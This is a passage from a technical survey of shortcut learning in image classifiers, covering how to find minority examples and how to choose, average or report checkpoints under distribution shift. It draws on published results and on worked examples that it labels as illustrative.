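| Random | 62.2% | 1.8% | 66.0% | 51.1% |
| Highest error scores | 88.1% | 52.7% | 35.2% | 28.5% |
| Separate scores for the two features | 91.9% | 83.4% | 79.4% | 84.3% |

Selecting examples with large errors worked much better than random selection on the first two datasets but much worse on MetaShift and UrbanCars. This is probably because many of the MetaShift and UrbanCars images with the largest errors had an unclear core feature.

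The last row comes from the study's own method, which tries to measure the difficulty of each feature separately. Its first model learns the shortcut. After each epoch, the method gives each example the weight e^(−ℓ/m), where ℓ is the example's loss and m is the median loss. An example with the median loss gets a weight of 0.37, and one with three times that loss gets 0.05. The method then freezes this model and trains a second one, adding the logarithms of the first model's predicted probabilities to the second's outputs. If the first model gives the correct label a probability of only 0.05, the second has to overcome a deficit of log 19, or 2.9, so it learns what the first one missed. Each model's average loss over training is the difficulty score for its feature.

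The method keeps examples with high shortcut scores, which are probably minority examples, and fills the remaining places with majority examples that cover a range of core difficulty. To check the scores, the study trained more models on images of only the birds. For the 100 images that the method rated as having the hardest birds, its scores closely matched those from the bird-only models (cosine similarity 0.92).

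A more direct measurement in the same study also suggests that networks learn the shortcut first on Waterbirds. At different points in ordinary training, the researchers gave a network birds and backgrounds cut out separately from images of landbirds on land. The network's outputs for the backgrounds settled much faster than its outputs for the birds. This establishes the order of learning for one dataset, but it doesn't show that there was a period when the network had learned nothing about birds.

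### Minority examples after convergence

Once a network fits every training example, there are no errors left to collect. Kumar (2026), in *Perturbation Sensitivity at Convergence*, proposes a test for this stage that requires no early checkpoint. It blurs each training image by a fixed amount and records whether the converged network changes its prediction. The blur spans about a tenth of the image's width, so it removes fine detail but keeps coarse shapes and colours. On Waterbirds, predictions changed far more often for minority examples:

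| | Predictions that changed |
|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 7.3% |
| Landbirds on water | 70.7% |
| Waterbirds on land | 69.6% |
| Waterbirds on water | 3.5% |

Of the 462 predictions that changed, 169 were for minority examples, giving a recall of 70% and a precision of 37%. Kumar then divided each class by whether the prediction for an image had changed, and trained a new network, sampling equally from the four resulting groups. Worst-group accuracy rose from 57.3% to 80.8%, compared with 85.8% when the sampling used the true groups. The evidence is preliminary because it comes from one dataset, one random seed and one level of blur, with no matched comparison with other methods.

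Kumar's explanation is that the network fits the majority with a shared rule but memorises minority examples individually, and the memorised answers are more fragile. This agrees with the finding by You and colleagues that removing a few channels lowered accuracy on minority training images but barely changed it on test images.

Blurring may also simply remove the details that identify a bird while leaving a lake or forest recognisable. Suppose the bird contributes 1 to the margin, and the background adds 0.6 on majority images and subtracts 0.6 on minority images, giving margins of 1.6 and 0.4. If blurring halves the bird's contribution, the margins become 1.1 and −0.1, so only the minority prediction changes. This can happen even when the network uses a general bird feature and has memorised nothing.

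Both explanations imply that the converged network still relies on the background. It classifies most minority training images correctly because finer detail outweighs the background, and this detail may belong to birds in general or to the particular photograph. Long training on Waterbirds therefore seems to supplement the shortcut without replacing it. Blurring minority test images that the network classifies correctly would help separate the two explanations, because it cannot have memorised those images. Loss of detail would be enough to explain Kumar's result if about 70% of these predictions also changed, but memorisation would be the better explanation if far fewer did.

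## Whether a stopping point can be chosen without data from the shifted distribution

Even if one checkpoint in a training run performs better under the shift than the others, a practitioner needs a measurement to identify it, and the choice of checkpoint can depend on which measurement is used. The table gives invented accuracies for a bird classifier at three points in training. The two kinds of bird are equally common. In the training distribution, 95% of the birds appear on the background that matches their kind, and after the shift 95% appear on the other background.

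| | Epoch 2 | Epoch 10 | Epoch 40 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 92% | 94% | 98% |
| Landbirds on water | 90% | 72% | 60% |
| Waterbirds on land | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| Waterbirds on water | 90% | 94% | 98% |
| ID accuracy | 90% | 93% | 96% |
| Worst-group accuracy | 62% | 70% | 58% |
| OOD accuracy | 77% | 72% | 61% |

ID accuracy is highest at epoch 40, worst-group accuracy at epoch 10, and OOD accuracy at epoch 2. Stopping at epoch 40 instead of epoch 2 lowers OOD accuracy by 16 points, and stopping at epoch 10 lowers it by 5. But epoch 2 is best only for this shift. If the new data consisted entirely of waterbirds on land, epoch 10 would be best.

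### Labelled data from the shifted distribution

*In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) measured how much results depend on having labels from the shifted distribution. Each model trains on several domains, such as photographs from different camera locations, and is then tested on a domain absent from training. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained 45,900 networks, covering nine algorithms and seven image datasets. For each algorithm, they tried 20 random settings of the hyperparameters, which are choices such as the learning rate that training itself does not adjust.

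They then picked the best setting in three ways. One used held-out data from the training domains. Another left out each training domain in turn and tested on it. The last, which they call an oracle, used labelled data from the test domain. The table compares ordinary training with invariant risk minimisation (IRM), an algorithm that looks for features on which the same classifier is best in every training domain:

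| Data used to choose the setting | Colored MNIST, ordinary | Colored MNIST, IRM | Seven datasets, ordinary | Seven datasets, IRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out data, training domains | 52.0% | 51.8% | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| Each training domain in turn | 34.2% | 36.3% | 63.8% | 62.9% |
| Test domain (oracle) | 58.5% | 70.2% | 68.9% | 69.2% |

IRM beats ordinary training on Colored MNIST by 12 points when models are selected using labels from the test domain (oracle selection), but it has no clear advantage when they are selected without those labels. Selecting models on a held-out training domain worked worst, perhaps because Colored MNIST has only three domains. With one reserved for testing and another held out, the model trains on a single domain, so it can't learn which correlations vary between domains.

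Across all seven datasets, the oracle raised the average for ordinary training by only two points. Most of this came from Colored MNIST (6.5 points) and a set of wildlife photographs (5.5 points), while the other five datasets each gained at most 1.4 points. Labels from the shifted distribution therefore seem to help a lot on some shifts and very little on others.

These figures don't measure the value of choosing a checkpoint, because Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz trained every network for a fixed number of steps and used only the final checkpoint for oracle selection. They did this to limit their use of test labels. Including earlier checkpoints would have given the oracle many more candidates.

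### Group labels and class labels

If the shift only changes how common each group is, group labels on ordinary validation data can replace data from the shifted distribution. But these labels still carry information about the shift, because defining the groups requires knowing which feature will become unreliable. *Rethinking the Evaluation Protocol of Domain Generalization* (2023) therefore argues that selecting by worst-group accuracy should count as oracle selection, at least for methods that claim to need no group information.

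Results for Just Train Twice show how much group-labelled validation data can matter. Liu and colleagues used such data to choose the method's settings and reported worst-group accuracy of 86.7% on Waterbirds and 81.1% on CelebA. *Change is Hard* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) tested the method without group labels in either training or validation and reported 71.2% and 48.3%. Ordinary training reached 69.1% and 57.6% under the same conditions. The two studies also searched over different settings, so the missing labels may not explain the whole difference.

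Yang and colleagues did find a useful substitute for group labels. They trained over 10,000 models, using 20 algorithms on 12 datasets, and compared rules for choosing when to stop. One rule was to keep the checkpoint with the highest worst-class accuracy, which is the lowest accuracy on any class and needs only ordinary labels. The table shows how many points of worst-group test accuracy two rules lost compared with an oracle that selected the best worst-group accuracy:

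| | Imbalanced classes | Loss, worst-class accuracy | Loss, overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CheXpert (chest X-rays) | yes | 0.4 | 30.9 |
| MIMICNotes (clinical notes) | yes | 0.1 | 19.9 |
| CelebA | yes | 5.0 | 18.6 |
| CivilComments | yes | 3.2 | 13.7 |
| MIMIC-CXR (chest X-rays) | no | 0.9 | 5.1 |
| MetaShift (cats and dogs) | no | 1.5 | 1.9 |
| Average | | 1.8 | 15.0 |

The advantage of worst-class accuracy is between 10 and 31 points on the four datasets the study lists as class-imbalanced, but 4.2 and 0.4 points on the other two. Much of this advantage probably comes from correcting a preference for the more common class. In CelebA, for example, the smallest group is blond men and blond hair is the rarer label, so a checkpoint that often misclassifies blond people has low worst-class and worst-group accuracy.

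Worst-class accuracy does not help choose a stopping point when the two classes are the same size and the shortcut is equally strong in both. Suppose the shortcut agrees with the label on 98% of each class. A network that uses only the shortcut then has a worst-class accuracy of 98% and a worst-group accuracy of zero. Selecting by worst-class accuracy would choose this network over one that is 95% accurate on every group.

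Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, built datasets of this kind, with 800 training images and 200 validation images. In one, made from the Camelyon17 tissue images, the label was whether the tissue contained cancer and the shortcut was the colour cast of the hospital's equipment. They trained a ResNet-18 from random weights and kept the checkpoint with the highest validation accuracy. This checkpoint reached 99.0% on the validation set, but only 55.3% on a balanced test set, where its worst-group accuracy was 9.2%.

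Selection was unreliable even with group labels, because each minority group had only two validation images. Delzer and Bender selected by average group accuracy, the mean over the four groups, so a single minority image could change the score by 12.5 points. A model that guesses on minority images classifies all four of them correctly one time in 16. Among 20 such models with independent results, the chance that at least one does so is 72%. A model with 90% accuracy on these groups classifies all four images correctly only 66% of the time, so it can easily score lower on them than one of the guessing models.

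This problem affected their comparison of methods for correcting trained networks. One method removes the shortcut's direction from the activations of a chosen layer. On the task of recognising blond hair with only one small group, validation accuracy was highest with the first layer, but test accuracy was highest with the sixth. On microscope images of ovarian follicles, the selected version of this method had an average group accuracy of 76.6% on the test set, while a rejected version that differed in one setting had 81.1%.

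### Unlabelled data from the shifted distribution

Collecting images from a new hospital is usually easier than getting experts to label them. *Agreement-on-the-Line* (Baek, Jiang et al., 2022) showed that unlabelled data can sometimes be enough to estimate OOD accuracy. The method uses the share of examples on which two models make the same prediction, called agreement, which can be measured without labels.

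They compared pairs of neural networks on the training distribution and on shifted data. Where Miller and colleagues' linear trend between ID and OOD accuracy holds, ID and OOD agreement also lie close to a line after the probit transform. For neural networks, the two lines have almost the same slope a and intercept b. The procedure is therefore to measure the agreement of many pairs of models, fit

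Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) = a Φ⁻¹(ID agreement) + b,

and put each model's ID accuracy through the same equation to estimate its OOD accuracy. From CIFAR-10 to CIFAR-10.1, the agreement line has a slope of 0.857 and an intercept of −0.205. For a model with 95% ID accuracy, this gives 0.857 × 1.645 − 0.205 = 1.205, or an OOD accuracy of 88.6%. The line through the true accuracies gives 87.9%.

A more accurate version also uses each model's own agreement with the others on the shifted data. For models h and h′, subtracting the agreement equation from the average of their two accuracy equations removes b:

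½[Φ⁻¹(OOD acc. of h) + Φ⁻¹(OOD acc. of h′)] = Φ⁻¹(OOD agreement) + a{½[Φ⁻¹(ID acc. of h) + Φ⁻¹(ID acc. of h′)] − Φ⁻¹(ID agreement)}.

Every term on the right-hand side can be measured without OOD labels. Each pair of models gives one equation, and with at least three models the equations determine every model's OOD accuracy.

On the eight shifts where the trend holds, this version's average error ranged from 0.3 to 3.9 percentage points. It also worked when all the models were checkpoints from one training run. Baek and colleagues saved a ResNet-18's predictions every five epochs on CIFAR-10 and a ResNet-50's every epoch on ImageNet. Their estimates of OOD accuracy were off by an average of 2.2 points for the ResNet-18 and 3.6 points for the ResNet-50.

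Practitioners can get some warning of when the method will fail, because they can check how linear the agreement is without any labels. On Camelyon17 and a set of wildlife photographs, agreement was only weakly linear (R² of 0.23 and 0.42), and the errors averaged about five points. The estimates were still better than those of most competing methods, several of which were off by 12 points or more on Camelyon17.

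The method is less useful for choosing a stopping point than these errors suggest. When agreement lies on a line with a positive slope, the simple version ranks checkpoints in the same order as ID accuracy does, so it can confirm that ordinary early stopping is reasonable but cannot find a better checkpoint. The version that uses each model's own OOD agreement can produce a different order, but an error of two to four points could hide a modest decline in OOD accuracy late in training.

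When a shortcut reverses under shift, measuring how often two checkpoints agree on unlabelled data cannot establish which one is better. In the two-feature model, a checkpoint from before the features cross at t = 163 and one from after agree on 90% of the training distribution but only 10% of the shifted data. These figures are the same whether the small but perfect feature is the core feature or the shortcut. Where the checkpoints disagree on the shifted data, the later one is right if that feature is the core feature, and the earlier one is right if it is the shortcut.

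### Data from the training distribution only

Without data from the shifted distribution, it may be impossible to tell that predictions will change under the shift. These two cases, which have identical training curves, are one example of a more general problem. A rule that uses only the training distribution selects the same checkpoint whichever of two predictive features later becomes unreliable. If the best checkpoint depends on which feature that is, the rule will be wrong for one of the two shifts.

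Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz conclude that choosing a model always requires an assumption about how the test data relate to the training data. The usual assumption is that they are alike, and it often fails. *Direct-Effect Risk Minimization for Domain Generalization* (2022) reports that checkpoints with high validation accuracy on the training domains did not do well on the test domain, and gives the spurious correlation in the validation set as a major reason. Another example is Jin and colleagues' language models, whose out-of-distribution accuracy peaked while their in-distribution loss was still falling.

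Signals from training have had some success in narrow settings. Monin's predictor predicted collapse better than chance, but only after learning from runs with the same perfect shortcut. Liu and Gurevych used the sensitivity of a network's predictions to its weights to find good times to unfreeze layers, which is a different decision from when to stop training. Neither result shows that a signal calibrated on one kind of shift would work on another.

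Human judgement can supply the missing information. One method in Delzer and Bender's comparison, counterfactual knowledge distillation, makes a small, realistic change to an image that flips the network's prediction, then asks a teacher whether the true class has changed. If fading a watermark changes the prediction from "smiling" to "not smiling", the teacher answers that the true class is the same. The share of changes that the teacher accepts as changing the true class, called feedback accuracy, in effect tests whether the network relies on the core feature. It requires neither group labels nor images from the shifted distribution.

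The method used this score to decide how long to fine-tune, and it had the highest average group accuracy on six of the nine datasets. But it also added the rejected images to the training data with their original labels, so the score may have contributed little. The teacher was a second network trained on balanced data, and a practitioner would have to use a person instead. The method brought no improvement on one version of Camelyon17.

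### Averaging checkpoints instead of choosing one

Choosing a checkpoint is even harder if OOD accuracy fluctuates between neighbouring checkpoints. *Ensemble of Averages* (2021) tracked a pretrained ResNet-50 through 5,000 steps of fine-tuning on PACS, a dataset of photographs, sketches and other image styles, and 10,000 steps on wildlife photographs. OOD accuracy was unstable during training, which made ID validation accuracy a poor guide to the best checkpoint. Averaging the model's weights across training steps reduced this instability.

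Averaging the weights helps because much of their movement late in training comes from the random choice of examples in each batch. If the weights fluctuate around a fixed point, their average lies closer to that point than a typical checkpoint does, so the practitioner doesn't have to find an unusually good checkpoint.

Cha, Chun and colleagues (2021) proposed SWAD, a way to choose which checkpoints to average. Earlier work had averaged a few checkpoints, usually fewer than ten, taken several epochs apart. SWAD averages the weights from every step between a start and an end point. Averaging starts when the ID validation loss first stops falling for a set number of checks, and ends when the loss has stayed above a chosen multiple of its value at the start. Across five datasets, OOD accuracy averaged 66.9%, compared with 63.3% for ordinary training, with gains ranging from 1.6 to 5.6 points.

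Cha and colleagues attribute the gains to flat minima, regions where small changes in the weights barely affect the loss. They prove that OOD error is at most the sum of the worst training loss near the chosen weights, a term for how far apart the two distributions are, and a term for the finite sample. Flatness reduces only the first term. If a shortcut's agreement with a perfect core feature falls from 90% to 10%, the second term alone is 0.8 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the bound barely limits OOD error under such a shift. The five datasets also don't include Colored MNIST, so the gains are weak evidence about reversed correlations.

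When reliance drifts in one direction instead of fluctuating, averaging weights can help or hurt. In a linear model, averaging weights is the same as averaging outputs, so the effect is easy to calculate. If the two-feature model's weights are averaged from the start of training, the features cross at about t = 364 instead of t = 163. Averaging therefore delays recovery when the core feature is catching up and damage when the shortcut is taking over. Starting the average later, as SWAD does, reduces both delays.

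Wortsman and colleagues (2022) applied a related idea to fine-tuning. They mixed the pretrained weights θ₀ with the fine-tuned weights θ₁ as (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁, with α between 0 and 1. A smaller α preserves more of the pretrained model's behaviour, which may include its use of features that fine-tuning has overridden.

In the two-feature model with a head start of r_c = 0.3 and a perfect shortcut, fine-tuning ends at r_s = 0.693 and r_c = 0.307. Mixing the initial and fine-tuned weights, with a fraction α from the fine-tuned model, gives r_s = 0.693α and r_c = 0.3 + 0.007α, so r_c remains larger than r_s if α is below 0.44. But in-distribution accuracy is 100% for every α, so it can't be used to find a safe value. The weights move in a straight line during fine-tuning in this model, so every mixture is also a checkpoint, and choosing α is the same problem as choosing when to stop. Deep networks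 still require a choice of α, although the mixture usually matches no checkpoint and could be better than all of them.

### What to do with the available data

A practitioner with labelled shifted data, or group labels, should first check whether there are enough examples to distinguish the checkpoints. For a group with a true accuracy of 80%, the standard error of the measured accuracy is 28 percentage points with two validation images, 4 with 100 and 2 with 400. When a group has only a handful of examples, comparing a few widely spaced checkpoints is probably better than searching through hundreds.

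If unlabelled shifted data are available, the agreement between checkpoints is a simple first test. If it lies close to the line, the checkpoint with the best ID accuracy is a reasonable choice. If it doesn't, the most useful examples to label are those on which an early and a late checkpoint disagree. In a two-class task, exactly one of the two is right on each of these examples. If the better checkpoint is right on three-quarters of them, labelling 25 chosen at random will identify it more than 99% of the time. This takes far fewer labels than measuring each checkpoint's accuracy separately.

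A practitioner with data only from the training distribution can choose a checkpoint by worst-class accuracy if the classes are imbalanced, and can average the weights over a period when the validation loss is flat. Neither method protects against an unknown shortcut. If a likely shortcut is easy to edit, changing it in validation images directly tests how much the model relies on it. Saving several checkpoints lets the practitioner revise the choice once shifted data become available.

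### Reporting the best checkpoint

Researchers usually have labelled test data from the shifted distribution, so they can find the checkpoint with the highest OOD accuracy. Reporting that peak as the method's result overstates the method's accuracy. Suppose 20 checkpoints are equally good and their measured accuracies vary independently with a standard deviation of 2 points. The highest will be about 3.7 points above the average, which is slightly more than SWAD's average gain over ordinary training. Neighbouring checkpoints resemble each other, so the real excess is often smaller, but it grows with the number of checkpoints and settings tried.

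Part of the peak may be real, because if OOD accuracy truly fluctuates during training, the best checkpoint is better on that distribution, although nobody could have found it without the labels. The rest of the peak is noise from a finite test set and would disappear on new examples. Choosing the checkpoint on one half of the shifted data and measuring its accuracy on the other half removes the part due to noise but not the real part.

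Comparisons between methods can also be unfair when both use the test labels. *Understanding Hessian Alignment for Domain Generalization* (2023) points out that oracle selection favours algorithms with more hyperparameters and training tricks, since these offer more ways to tune the model to the test data. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz recommend that researchers label oracle results as such and state how they limited access to the test domain. A study of early stopping would be more informative if it also reported the OOD accuracy of the final checkpoint, the one that ID validation selects, and the best one. On that run, a better stopping rule could improve on ID validation by at most the difference between the last two.
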